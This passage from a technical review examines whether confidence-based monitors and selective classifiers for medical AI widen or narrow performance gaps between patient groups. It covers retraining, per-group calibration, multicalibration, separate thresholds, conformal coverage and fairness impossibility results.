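| Lu and colleagues (mammography) | Breast density, race | Four scores from dropout | Wider with all four |
| Lu and colleagues (mammography) | Breast density, scanner | Four scores from dropout | Narrower with variance, wider with the others |
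| *Data-Driven Priors* | Deterioration in hospital, age | Selective AUC | All groups gained, but the gap was wider than with the earlier model |
| Lu and colleagues (skin colour) | Skin conditions, skin type | Prediction sets | Separate cut-offs: more even coverage at a 70% target, less even set sizes |
| *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution* | Mouth and skin lesions, several groups | Prediction sets | Mostly stable coverage by patient group, uneven by diagnosis |
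| Shui and colleagues | Skin lesions and multiple sclerosis, age and sex | Calibration error | Large gaps by age, small or none by sex |
| Shen and colleagues | Eye, skin and chest images, age and sex | Calibration error | Gaps of 19 to 30 points by age, about 5 by sex |

The studies disagree partly because patient groups often differ in which diseases they have. For example, the two studies of ISIC images disagree about which age group fares worse. Mehta and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of each diagnosis in both age groups, and the baseline was slightly less accurate for younger patients. The 2026 conformal study found lower coverage in older patients, who more often have the diagnoses that its prediction sets cover poorly.

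We can estimate how much this matters by applying the conformal study's coverage for each diagnosis to the mix of diagnoses in Mehta and colleagues' two age groups. For the six diagnoses that the studies share, coverage would be about 81% in patients aged 60 or over and 88% in younger ones, even if the prediction sets were equally reliable for both ages within every diagnosis. It is useful to test both matched and unmatched groups, because matching shows whether a monitor performs differently on similar cases but removes differences in case mix that would affect patients in practice.

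The size of the initial gap also matters. If a balanced model starts with a gap of 0.6 points, that gap can hardly shrink, so random variation is more likely to widen it. This may explain part of the widening in Mehta and colleagues' skin-lesion results. It can't explain all the results with balanced models, because the gap in ADAS-13 error started larger than the baseline's and still grew.

The choice of score matters too, as the mammography results show, but no score has given consistent results across tasks. Whether researchers find a gap also depends on how they measure performance. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers and found a significant race difference in the false positive rate in all of them, but a significant difference in AUC in only 40. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can miss differences that appear when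 every group shares one. Monitors normally use a shared threshold too, so evaluating them by AUC could miss differences in the same way.

Much of the recent work on heart recordings compares groups using measures that don't show whether a model is more confident in its errors for one group than for another. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) compares predictions of heart failure by race and sex using the C-index, a ranking measure similar to AUC. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) relies mainly on AUC and a related measure to compare groups by age, sex and race. In breast cancer screening, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) calculates uncertainty with dropout, but its detailed tables by race, age and breast density cover the classifier's performance rather than its uncertainty.

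None of the studies in the table tested a second-stage monitor, and none reported the share of each group's errors that a monitor missed. The voxel-level false-alarm data for brain tumours come closest. The work on EMM and the augmentation-sensitivity score, described earlier, doesn't provide this evidence either. Whether a separate monitor inherits a classifier's bias against a demographic group is therefore still largely untested in medicine.

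## Which methods make monitoring narrow the gap?

To make monitoring narrow the gap, a developer can retrain the classifier, change the monitor's features or score, calibrate the score for each group, or change the rule for accepting predictions. Retraining requires access to the classifier and usually requires knowing each training patient's group. Methods that use only the classifier's output can also be used with products that a hospital cannot retrain, but they cannot add information that the score lacks.

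### Retraining the classifier

Filtering tends to widen gaps when the classifier starts out much less accurate for some groups. In the last experiment of *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues therefore tried closing the gap first. They retrained their classifiers with group DRO, which chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

max over groups *g* of E[loss(θ) | *g*].

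Even a small group, such as patients with an effusion and no drain, then determines the whole objective if it has the highest loss.

The retrained classifiers had much smaller gaps before any filtering. When the monitor accepted fewer predictions, accuracy rose in every group. In the worst group, it rose about as fast as under the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data but not for new patients.

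A monitor that matches the reference no longer puts the worst group at a disadvantage, but a monitor could in principle do better. Jones and colleagues also define a "Robin Hood" reference. It accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions, but takes the correct ones from the worst group first and the wrong ones from the best group first. The standard classifiers' monitors fell far short of this reference. No real monitor could implement it, because it requires knowing which predictions are wrong.

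Other studies have had less success with fairer training. Mehta and colleagues found that balancing the data or using group DRO could make filtering widen a gap, and T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) found that common bias mitigation methods often worsened differences in reliability between groups in legal text. These findings are compatible with the group DRO experiment because groups with equal accuracy can have different margins. The next table shows two made-up groups with normally distributed margins and a shared threshold of 1.

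| Margins | Accuracy on all predictions | Accuracy on accepted predictions | Acceptance rate | Missed-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% | 14% | 41% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 84.1% | 91.2% | 76% | 42% | 18% |

Filtering creates a gap of about 4.5 points between these groups, even though a fairness check on the classifier alone would find no difference. The gap arises because the second group's margins are more spread out, so more of its errors have high confidence.

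Jones and colleagues prove a related result for two groups whose margins have the same log-concave shape but different means and spreads. If the classifier is right more than half the time in both groups, the less accurate group can match the group-agnostic reference at every threshold only if its margins are less spread out than the other group's. On Waterbirds with standard training, the less accurate group's margins were more spread out.

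Group DRO produced similar margins across groups in these experiments, although its objective doesn't require them. Those similar margins explain why filtering worked so much better. The choice of groups may also have helped. Jones and colleagues grouped patients by both diagnosis and device, so patients with an effusion and no device had their own term in the objective. If a developer groups patients only by age, a classifier can do well on young patients overall and still miss most of their melanomas.

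### A score that means the same in every group

Suppose a classifier gives two patients a 70% chance of having an effusion, and one of them has a drain. If the 70% is accurate for patients with drains but too low for those without, a shared threshold treats the two groups differently. *Sufficiency* rules this out. It requires that, among patients with the same score, the chance of disease does not depend on the group:

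P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *D* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *D* = *b*)

for every score *r* and every pair of groups *a* and *b*. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, impose the same condition on the features a network computes just before its final layer.

They prove that if the score is also calibrated in each group, so that both sides of the equation equal *r*, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in every group. With two possible diagnoses, the classifier's confidence is the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*, and calibration means that this equals the share of predictions made at that confidence that are correct. A group's accuracy on accepted predictions therefore equals their average confidence. Raising the threshold removes the least confident predictions, so the average confidence of the rest rises. The same argument applies to precision, the share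 of positive predictions that are correct.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap narrows. Suppose half the predictions in group A have a confidence of 0.99 and half 0.6, while half of those in group B have 0.75 and half 0.65. If every confidence is accurate, keeping only predictions above 0.7 raises accuracy from 79.5% to 99% in A and from 70% to 75% in B. Both groups improve, but the gap grows from 9.5 points to 24. Bu and colleagues expect gaps to shrink in practice because precision in the best group soon approaches 100%, after which only the other groups can improve.

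Sufficiency also cannot protect a group that consists entirely of sick patients. Patients with an effusion and no drain all have the condition, so a score of 0.3 can never be accurate for that group. Bu and colleagues define their groups only by whether a patient has a device, so each group contains both sick and healthy patients. Their guarantee covers patients without a device as a whole, but the classifier could still miss many untreated effusions among them.

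To train such a classifier, Bu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. They fit a separate small predictor for each group, all using the same features. For each training image, they compare how well its own group's predictor fits the true label with how well the predictor of a randomly drawn group does. If the group's own predictor is usually better, the features still mean different things in different groups. The penalty is the average difference:

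λ · average of [log *q*(*y* | features; own group) − log *q*(*y* | features; random group)],

where *q* is the probability a predictor gives the true label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between refitting the group predictors and adjusting the features to reduce the penalty. The final classifier uses one predictor for everybody, so it doesn't need a new patient's group.

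The table shows results across all acceptance rates. The first figure is the area under the curve of accuracy against acceptance rate, and the second is the area between the two groups' precision curves.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.931, 0.220 | 0.911, 0.116 | 0.887, 0.021 |
| CelebA (hair colour, by gender) | 0.852, 0.094 | 0.965, 0.018 | 0.975, 0.013 |
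| CivilComments (toxicity, by mention of Christianity) | 0.888, 0.026 | 0.944, 0.013 | 0.943, 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device (effusion, by device) | 0.929, 0.064 | 0.933, 0.080 | 0.934, 0.031 |

The sufficiency penalty produced the smallest precision gap on all four datasets. On the chest X-rays, it halved the gap without lowering overall accuracy. On Adult, it lowered overall accuracy substantially, although the researchers had made that dataset unusually biased by removing all but 50 of the high earners of one sex.

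Group DRO widened the precision gap on the chest X-rays, even though it had helped every group in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The results may differ because Jones and colleagues compared accuracy among patients with the same true diagnosis, while precision also depends on how common the condition is in each group. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of patients with an effusion and 80% of patients without one, whether or not they have a device. If 60% of patients with a device and 20% of patients without a device have an effusion, precision is 86% for patients with a device and 50% for the others.

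It takes less work to replace the confidence score and leave the classifier unchanged, as in the earlier switch from the logit difference to the maximum logit. Sahoo and colleagues propose a useful test for such changes, which is to check whether the new score does better than a mixture of the original score and random noise, since adding noise also evens out acceptance rates. On Waterbirds, with their main prompts, the maximum logit gave an error rate 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than noise did at the same acceptance gap. On NICO++, it had no such advantage in any of the three models.

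### Filtering predictions of a quantity

Medical models that predict a number, such as a patient's future costs or a cognitive score, often output only the expected value, so the developer has to train a separate uncertainty estimator. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) show that selecting predictions by estimated uncertainty can increase the error for a smaller group. When they kept only the predictions of annual medical expenses with low estimated variance, the error fell for women, who made up about two thirds of the data, but rose for men.

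Their made-up example shows how this happens. As one input rises, outcomes become noisier in the majority and less noisy in the minority. Nine in ten training cases come from the majority, so the model learns the majority's pattern. When a minority patient has a low value of this input, the model's uncertainty estimate is low even though the outcome is especially hard to predict. Basing the estimate only on the other input, which affects both groups the same way, solves the problem but slightly increases overall error.

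Shah and colleagues require each group's mean squared error to fall as the monitor accepts fewer predictions. Sufficiency guarantees this, but so does the weaker condition that the outcome's mean and variance, given the features, are the same in every group. If the variance estimate is correct for a group, the group's mean squared error on accepted predictions equals their average estimated variance, so removing the most uncertain predictions lowers it.

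Each condition has its own algorithm. On the medical expenses data, the sufficiency penalty cut the area under the men's error curve from 0.0442 to 0.0167 and the women's from 0.0342 to 0.0207. However, a different network reached 0.0175 for men with no penalty, so much of the gain may have come from correcting an unsuitable model. Adding the second penalty to that network reduced the area further, to 0.0120. On data about crime in US communities, the area between the two groups' curves shrank by only 4% to 6%. A third dataset came from a trial with premature infants, but the outcomes were simulated, and the test set included about 28 of the 139 treated infants.

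### Calibrating each group

Calibrating confidence separately for each group can change which predictions a monitor accepts at a given acceptance rate, which a correction that keeps all scores in the same order cannot do. In the earlier example, where the classifier gave every prediction a confidence of 0.8, group calibration would change the confidence to 0.9 for the more accurate group and 0.7 for the less accurate one. A monitor with a threshold of 0.75 would then defer every prediction for the less accurate group. This would leave no unflagged errors in that group, but the classifier would be useless for those patients. Group calibration makes a confidence score correspond to the same probability of being correct in every group, but it does not improve the monitor's ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones within a group.

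Cluster-Focal, the method of Shui and colleagues, tries to improve calibration without using group labels. It has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and measure the difference between its confidence and the outcome for each training image, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A confident mistake scores close to 1 and a confident correct answer close to 0. Then sort the images into four clusters by this difference.
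2. Train a new classifier, giving each cluster equal weight. If confident mistakes make up 5% of the images, for example, they now get 25% of the weight.

The second stage also uses focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the probability given to the true diagnosis. The factor is 0.001 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.512 when *p* is 0.2. Making the network more confident in answers it already gets right therefore reduces the loss by almost nothing.

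Shui and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 skin images and on scans from 602 patients with multiple sclerosis. When they grouped the multiple sclerosis patients by sex, the method reduced calibration error in the worse group by around 8% and prediction performance by around 2%. For skin lesions, the reductions were 4% and 2%. Three other methods that do not need group labels left the classifier poorly calibrated for older patients with multiple sclerosis.

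These are some of the best results on real patients, but they measure calibration error, and the study doesn't report how many errors a monitor would then catch in each group. The first stage also looks for confident mistakes in the classifier's own training data, where the classifier can hide mistakes by memorising the labels. Shui and colleagues train the first classifier for less time than the second (10 passes through the skin images, compared with 60), which should reduce this problem.

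CALIN, from Shen and colleagues, requires no training. It corrects a model that answers questions about images, in this case GPT-4o-mini. CALIN first prompts the model, without an image, to answer whether "an arbitrary fundus" (the back of the eye) shows glaucoma. The prompt contains no evidence for either answer, so the model should give "yes" and "no" equal probability. Any imbalance measures the model's bias towards one answer.

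Suppose the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8. CALIN divides later probabilities by 0.8 for "yes" and by 0.2 for "no", then converts the results into probabilities with a softmax. If the model gives a real image a 0.7 probability of glaucoma, the division yields 0.875 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and the corrected probability of glaucoma is 0.35. The correction can therefore change the diagnosis as well as the confidence.

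CALIN then repeats the question for each group, for example by asking about an arbitrary fundus "of a male". This gives a separate correction for each group, but answers to such odd questions can be unstable. The method therefore combines the two. If *U* is the population's correction for an answer and *S* the group's, the final correction is

*U* + (*S* − *U*) · exp(−|*S* − *U*| / (√α + 1)),

where α is the largest difference found in any group. A group correction close to the population's stays almost intact, while an extreme one has little influence.

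| Images | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Gap by age, before → after | Gap by sex, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye (364 patients) | 78.3% → 78.6% | 19.1 → 6.0 | 19.4 → 9.5 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
| Skin (1,062 patients) | 74.8% → 74.8% | 23.7 → 2.7 | 30.3 → 3.1 | 5.0 → 4.4 |
| Chest (1,062 patients) | 66.4% → 68.6% | 28.1 → 17.1 | 23.3 → 1.6 | 4.9 → 3.7 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. Accuracy did not fall in any task, and the gaps by age shrank considerably. For chest X-rays, however, the calibration error was 17 points, which shows that a small gap can also mean the model is badly calibrated for both groups.

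CALIN may also be fragile. On skin images, the population correction alone left an age gap of 29.8 points. The group correction alone left a gap of 22.7 points and cut accuracy to 64.9%. Only a combination of the two worked well, and Shen and colleagues tested it on one model. CALIN needs each patient's age or sex and the model's probabilities, but not the model's weights. It would not work with an ordinary image classifier, which cannot answer a question about an imaginary male patient.

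### Calibrating many overlapping groups

Separate corrections for women and for patients over 60 can still leave the scores unreliable for women over 60. Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, addresses this because its groups can overlap. Rabanser and Papernot give a version for selective classification, which measures the largest remaining error as

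max over *c* of |E[(*Y* − *h*(*X*)) · *c*(*X*, *h*)]|.

For a monitor, *Y* can be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *h* is the confidence. Each function *c* selects a group of patients. The group can be defined partly by the confidence, as in "women over 60 for whom the confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9".

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies multicalibration to language models. Its algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the calibration error, corrects the scores there, and repeats. For example, if predictions for women over 60 have a confidence of about 0.9 but only 70% are right, the algorithm lowers those scores to 0.7. Each round reduces the mean squared error, and the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds. The algorithm needs scores, labelled cases and group membership, but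 no access to the classifier's internals.

The main obstacle is the amount of data and computation required. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes full multicalibration as infeasible in practice with more than a few classes, because each prediction is then a list of probabilities. A monitor that estimates only the probability that the classifier is right avoids this problem, but it still has to handle many groups. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that the number of intersecting groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that corrections based on a handful of patients can overfit. PMCBoost, a leading implementation, was tested with at most three attributes, or about 14 to 28 intersecting groups.

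### Separate thresholds

A hospital could also leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives theoretical support for doing this with the diagnosis itself, where group-specific thresholds on the probability of disease can produce the most accurate classifiers that satisfy several common fairness constraints. For thresholds on confidence, the benefit depends on how well the score separates right from wrong predictions within each group.

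The earlier example with normal margins shows how severe this limit can be. At a shared threshold of 1, accuracy among accepted predictions is 95.6% in the group with a mean margin of 1 and 68.2% in the group with a mean of 0.25. To bring the second group up to 95.6%, the hospital would have to raise that group's threshold to about 6, and the monitor would then accept roughly five in a billion of its predictions. If the hospital instead lowered that group's threshold to about 0.66, so that the monitor accepted 52% of predictions in both groups, the second group's accuracy would fall to 65.3%. Choosing separate thresholds to equalise acceptance can therefore widen the error gap.

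Results are much better for prediction sets, which only have to include the true label often enough. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied photographs of birds and faces. In one setting with a shared threshold, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst group by up to 34.5 points without retraining. With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points, compared with up to 35.8 points under a shared threshold.

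Hospitals still have reason to retrain their classifiers, because a set can meet its target by listing both possible diagnoses, which leaves the decision to a doctor. In the earlier study of skin photographs, separate thresholds for each skin type made set sizes much less even. Octadion and colleagues found that when each group had its own threshold, robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, so the two approaches complement each other.

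Choosing thresholds for broad groups can also hurt people who belong to more than one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts decision thresholds lowered accuracy in the worst-off intersectional group by 13.3 points on average. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, fell by only 3.2 points, which means that much of the loss came from a shift in the balance between false positives and false negatives.

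### Abstaining when the evidence rules out both answers

O'Neill and Costello propose a *Fair Bayesian* classifier that abstains when there is enough evidence to show that any single answer would be wrong for many people. They argue that flagging cases when the evidence is weak, as most monitors do, penalises small groups. In the Adult census data, 37% of non-white people share their exact combination of recorded attributes with at most 24 others, compared with 9% of white people.

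It treats everyone with identical attributes as a group and requires one prediction for the whole group. It then uses the observed outcomes to test whether "all positive" or "all negative" is statistically plausible:

- If 5 of 737 people have the outcome, only "all negative" passes, so the classifier predicts that.
- If 3 of 6 do, both answers pass because the group is so small. The classifier chooses the one that best fits the broader groups to which these people belong.
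- If 51 of 100 do, neither passes, and the classifier abstains.

In the last case, the group needs another variable that separates those who have the outcome from those who don't, rather than more people with the same attributes. In a hospital, that variable might come from an additional test.

The classifier abstained for 50.4% of people in the Adult data and was 94.2% accurate on the rest. It abstained for 9.6% in COMPAS (reoffending), with 77.6% accuracy on the rest, and for 11.3% in Bank Marketing, with 93.6%. These accuracies were higher than those of a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibrated model. The advantage was largest on COMPAS, where the next-best model reached 68.7%.

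However, O'Neill and Costello gave their classifier all the data, including the outcomes it was then tested on, while the other models trained on 80%. The 5,388 people in COMPAS have 1,485 different combinations of attributes, so many groups are tiny, and the classifier can often do well by repeating the recorded outcome. O'Neill and Costello argue that the method cannot overfit in the usual sense, but without a test on new people we can't tell how much of its advantage would hold for them. The method also replaces the classifier instead of monitoring it, and requires categorical inputs, so it cannot process scans. They did not test it on patients.

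### Flagging predictions that depend on a protected attribute

Another kind of monitor checks for unfair reasoning instead of probable errors. Prediction sensitivity, an earlier method, multiplies how strongly each input affects the prediction by how strongly it affects an estimate of the person's protected status, then adds up the products. A high total suggests that the prediction depends on an attribute such as race. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the system can then raise an alarm before anyone acts on the prediction. The calculation uses gradients, so it requires access to the classifier's internals.

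Barker and Kazakov (2026), in *Reasonable Doubt in the Face of Bias*, combine a similar sensitivity analysis with an uncertainty estimate. Their monitor, EviFair, uses a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities to estimate how much evidence supports a prediction. It flags predictions that depend too heavily on protected attributes. They report that it substantially reduces group disparities on standard fairness benchmarks with minimal loss of performance. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, in *A Fair Selective Classifier to Put Humans in the Loop*, propose a classifier that abstains when a prediction is unfair or uncertain and can pass the case to a human expert.

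Such monitors may be less suited to medicine than to lending or hiring. Age is a legitimate reason to suspect some diseases, so a monitor that penalised any dependence on age would flag many correct diagnoses. It would also fail to flag an effusion that the classifier missed because the patient had no drain, unless the developer had listed the drain as a protected attribute.

### What works with a sealed product?

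Many hospitals buy classifiers that they cannot inspect or retrain. The table compares what the methods need.

| Method | Group labels | Access to the classifier | Reported or likely cost | Tested on patient data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | In training | Retraining | Lower accuracy on Adult | Chest X-rays |
| Sufficiency penalty | In training | Retraining | Lower accuracy on Adult | Chest X-rays |
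| Penalties for regression | In training | Retraining | Slightly higher overall error on crime data | Medical expenses; infants with simulated outcomes |
| Cluster-Focal | None | Retraining | About 2% of performance | Skin images, multiple sclerosis scans |
| CALIN | In use | Probabilities and prompts | No loss of accuracy | Eye, skin and chest images |
| Multicalibration | In calibration and use | Confidence scores | Many labelled cases | No |
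| Separate thresholds | In calibration and use | Confidence scores | More deferrals or larger sets in some groups | Skin photographs (prediction sets) |
| Fair Bayesian classifier | As ordinary inputs | Replaces the classifier | Abstains on 10% to 50% | No |
| EviFair | Protected attributes | Dirichlet-based model | Minimal loss of performance | No |

If the product reveals a confidence score, the hospital can use multicalibration or separate thresholds. If it gives only a yes-or-no answer, the hospital has no score to adjust and needs a second-stage monitor. The hospital controls that monitor's training, so it can apply nearly all these methods to it, including those that require retraining. For example, it could train the networks that re-read each scan with group DRO, which should reduce the monitor's errors in the worse-served group. The earlier calculations suggest that this matters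 more than using a different architecture. None of the experiments above tested this approach.

The hospital would also need enough local errors from each group. With 50 known errors in group B, a measured missed-error rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a separate threshold for that group could fit noise. Pulling extreme group estimates towards the population's value, as CALIN does, would reduce that risk but leave part of any real difference uncorrected.

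## Can a monitor treat groups equally on every measure?

A hospital that can adjust its monitor for each group still has to decide what to make equal across groups. It could equalize the share of errors the monitor catches, the error rate among accepted predictions, or the share of patients deferred. If the classifier makes more errors in one group than in another, equalizing one of these measures will usually leave the others unequal.

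### Why equal detection means unequal deferral

Suppose the classifier's error rate in a group is *e*. The monitor catches a share *t* of the errors (one minus the missed-error rate) and flags a share *f* of the correct predictions. The deferral rate is then

*d* = *et* + (1 − *e*)*f*,

and the error rate among accepted predictions is

*e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *d*).

Monitor 1, from the made-up example at the start, catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct predictions. With classifier error rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B, the formula gives deferral rates of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15% and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. Whenever *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the deferral rates differ by

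(*e_B* − *e_A*)(*t* − *f*).

This is zero only if the classifier's error rates are equal in the two groups or *t* = *f*. A monitor with *t* = *f* flags right and wrong predictions equally often, so it does no better than choosing patients at random. A perfect monitor (*t* = 1, *f* = 0) defers exactly the classifier's errors, so it still defers 10% of patients in A and 20% in B.

The hospital could instead move only B's threshold. The next table assumes that the monitor separates errors from correct predictions equally well in both groups. In each group, its scores for errors and for correct predictions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the means are 1.53 standard deviations apart.

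| Target | Errors caught (A, B) | False-alarm rate (A, B) | Deferred (A, B) | Error rate among accepted (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detection | 60%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 15%, 20% | 4.7%, 10.0% |
| Equal deferral | 60%, 50% | 10%, 6% | 15%, 15% | 4.7%, 11.8% |
| Equal accepted error | 60%, 87% | 10%, 34% | 15%, 45% | 4.7%, 4.7% |

The hospital has to accept half of B's wrong predictions if it wants the same deferral rate in both groups. Equalising the error rate among accepted predictions instead requires it to flag 87% of B's wrong predictions. The monitor is no better in B than in A, so a threshold that strict also flags a third of B's correct predictions, and almost half of B's patients then need a review.

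A monitor can have equal deferral rates and equal accepted error in both groups only if it performs much better in B. Suppose it defers 20% of each group and leaves an error rate of 5% among accepted predictions, which is 40 errors among 800 accepted predictions per 1,000 patients. It would have to catch 60 of A's 100 errors with 140 false alarms, and 160 of B's 200 errors with only 40 false alarms. At the table's deferral rate of 15%, even a perfect monitor could not reach 5% in B, because it would have to catch more than 150 errors by flagging only 150 patients.

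### Equal acceptance at every threshold

A group's acceptance rate is the share of its scores that reach the threshold. Two groups can have equal acceptance rates at one threshold and unequal rates at another. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the rates are equal at every threshold if and only if the score is independent of group, which means that the groups have identical score distributions.

If a classifier is more accurate for one group than another, a monitor that is calibrated within each group cannot accept both at the same rate at every threshold. Equal acceptance rates at every threshold require identical score distributions, and so the same average confidence. Calibration makes each group's average confidence equal its accuracy, so the groups would also need the same accuracy.

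The size of the difference depends on how the score ranks the groups. Let π be a group's share of all patients and *r* the probability that a random member of the group scores higher than a random non-member. Sahoo and colleagues show that, averaged over all overall acceptance rates from 0 to 100%, the group's own acceptance rate falls short by

(1 − π)(½ − *r*).

For example, a group that makes up 20% of patients and has *r* = 0.4 has an average shortfall of 8 percentage points. The shortfall at the threshold a hospital uses can be larger or smaller than this average, or reversed.

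### How this differs from the classic impossibility results

A similar conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible. The false-positive rate (FPR), the false-negative rate (FNR) and the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct (PPV) obey

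FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. In the data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If *p* differs and PPV is the same, the groups cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They required calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the condition, and the same average score among people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the condition is almost equally common in both groups.

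Chouldechova's formula also applies to a monitor if we replace "the defendant reoffends" with "the classifier is wrong", which makes *p* the classifier's error rate. Monitor 1 has equal error rates in both groups, but 40% of its flags in A and 60% in B are real classifier errors, so a flag is stronger evidence of an error in B.

However, retraining a classifier can change its error rate but not how many patients have a disease. The conflict between monitoring targets can therefore shrink or disappear even if the groups' disease rates still differ. It can also arise between groups with the same disease rate if the classifier is less accurate for one of them.

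Even a perfect monitor, which satisfies all the conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, defers twice as many patients in B as in A. Chouldechova set aside the requirement that both groups be rated high-risk equally often, because it is hard to justify for reoffending. The corresponding requirement for a monitor, equal deferral, is easier to justify because every deferral uses a clinician's time and may delay a diagnosis.

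### Conformal prediction and equal coverage

Another target, from conformal prediction, is that the set of possible diagnoses should contain the true one equally often in every group. The set includes every diagnosis whose misfit score is no higher than a cut-off. To find the cut-off, the developer sorts the misfit scores of the *n* calibration cases from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of sets that may miss the true diagnosis. With 99 cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

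If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the misfit score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

Because this guarantee is only an average over all patients, *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed *equalised coverage*, which means calibrating separately in each group so that the guarantee holds for each. If no scores are tied, a group's coverage is also at most 1/(*n* + 1) above the target, where *n* is now the number of calibration cases from that group. Both bounds hold on average over possible calibration samples. With 99 cases, the coverage a hospital gets typically varies by about three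 percentage points either way, and with 30 cases by about five.

They tested the idea by predicting how much 15,656 people in a US survey would use medical services. The method gives a range for each person instead of a set. With one cut-off for everybody, all the ranges had the same length (2.91 on a logarithmic scale), and they contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate cut-offs brought both groups to about 90%, but the average length became 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

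Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that ranges of unequal length are themselves unfair. They answer that a wider range openly shows the model's greater uncertainty about a group, which may prompt the developer to collect more data or measure something more informative. Their results also show that better uncertainty estimates can help equalize coverage. When they built the ranges from a model of the outcome's upper and lower quantiles instead of its mean, a single cut-off for both groups gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.4%.

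With only two possible diagnoses, set coverage is closely related to deferral. If a hospital sends every patient with a two-diagnosis set to a doctor and accepts the other predictions, every deferred patient's set contains the correct diagnosis. If no sets are empty, a set therefore misses the correct diagnosis only when the hospital accepts a wrong prediction. Equal set coverage then means an equal number of accepted errors per 100 patients, or equal *e*(1 − *t*). Group A in the table has four accepted errors per 100 patients. To match that in B, the monitor has to catch 80% of B's errors, which means deferring 36% of B's patients. The error rate among accepted predictions is then 6.2% in B and 4.7% in A, because B has fewer accepted predictions. The groups therefore have equal set coverage but different rates of deferral and accepted error.

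*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025), a single-author preprint, measured this effect on six non-medical datasets. The simulated system deferred every case with a two-label set, and the coverage target was 90%.

| Dataset | Gap in set coverage, shared → separate cut-offs | Gap in deferral rate, shared → separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5.0 → 1.2 points | 5.1 → 12.9 points |
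| Bank Marketing | 2.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 3.0 |
| ACS Income | 0.8 → 0.8 | 3.4 → 5.4 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1 → 1.3 | 3.4 → 7.7 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1.8 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 10.8 |
| German Credit | 3.5 → 5.7 | 6.1 → 24.7 |

Separate cut-offs widened the deferral gap on all six datasets but clearly narrowed the coverage gap on only two. On German Credit, they made both gaps worse, and the system deferred 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other. The dataset had only about 100 calibration cases for both sexes combined, so the separate cut-offs were noisy. The preprint's headline averages do not match its results for individual datasets. It reports a 26% fall in the average coverage gap, but the plain mean across datasets fell by only about 6%.

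Tasar also tried cut-offs between the shared and separate ones. The deferral gap grew steadily as the cut-offs moved towards the separate ones, and no intermediate setting minimised both gaps. Tasar attributes the conflict to differences in the groups' base rates, such as their shares of high earners. The algebra above suggests that it depends instead on the classifier's error rates and on how well its confidence separates right from wrong predictions. The data fit this second explanation better, since the base rates differed most on Adult but the deferral gap grew most on German Credit.

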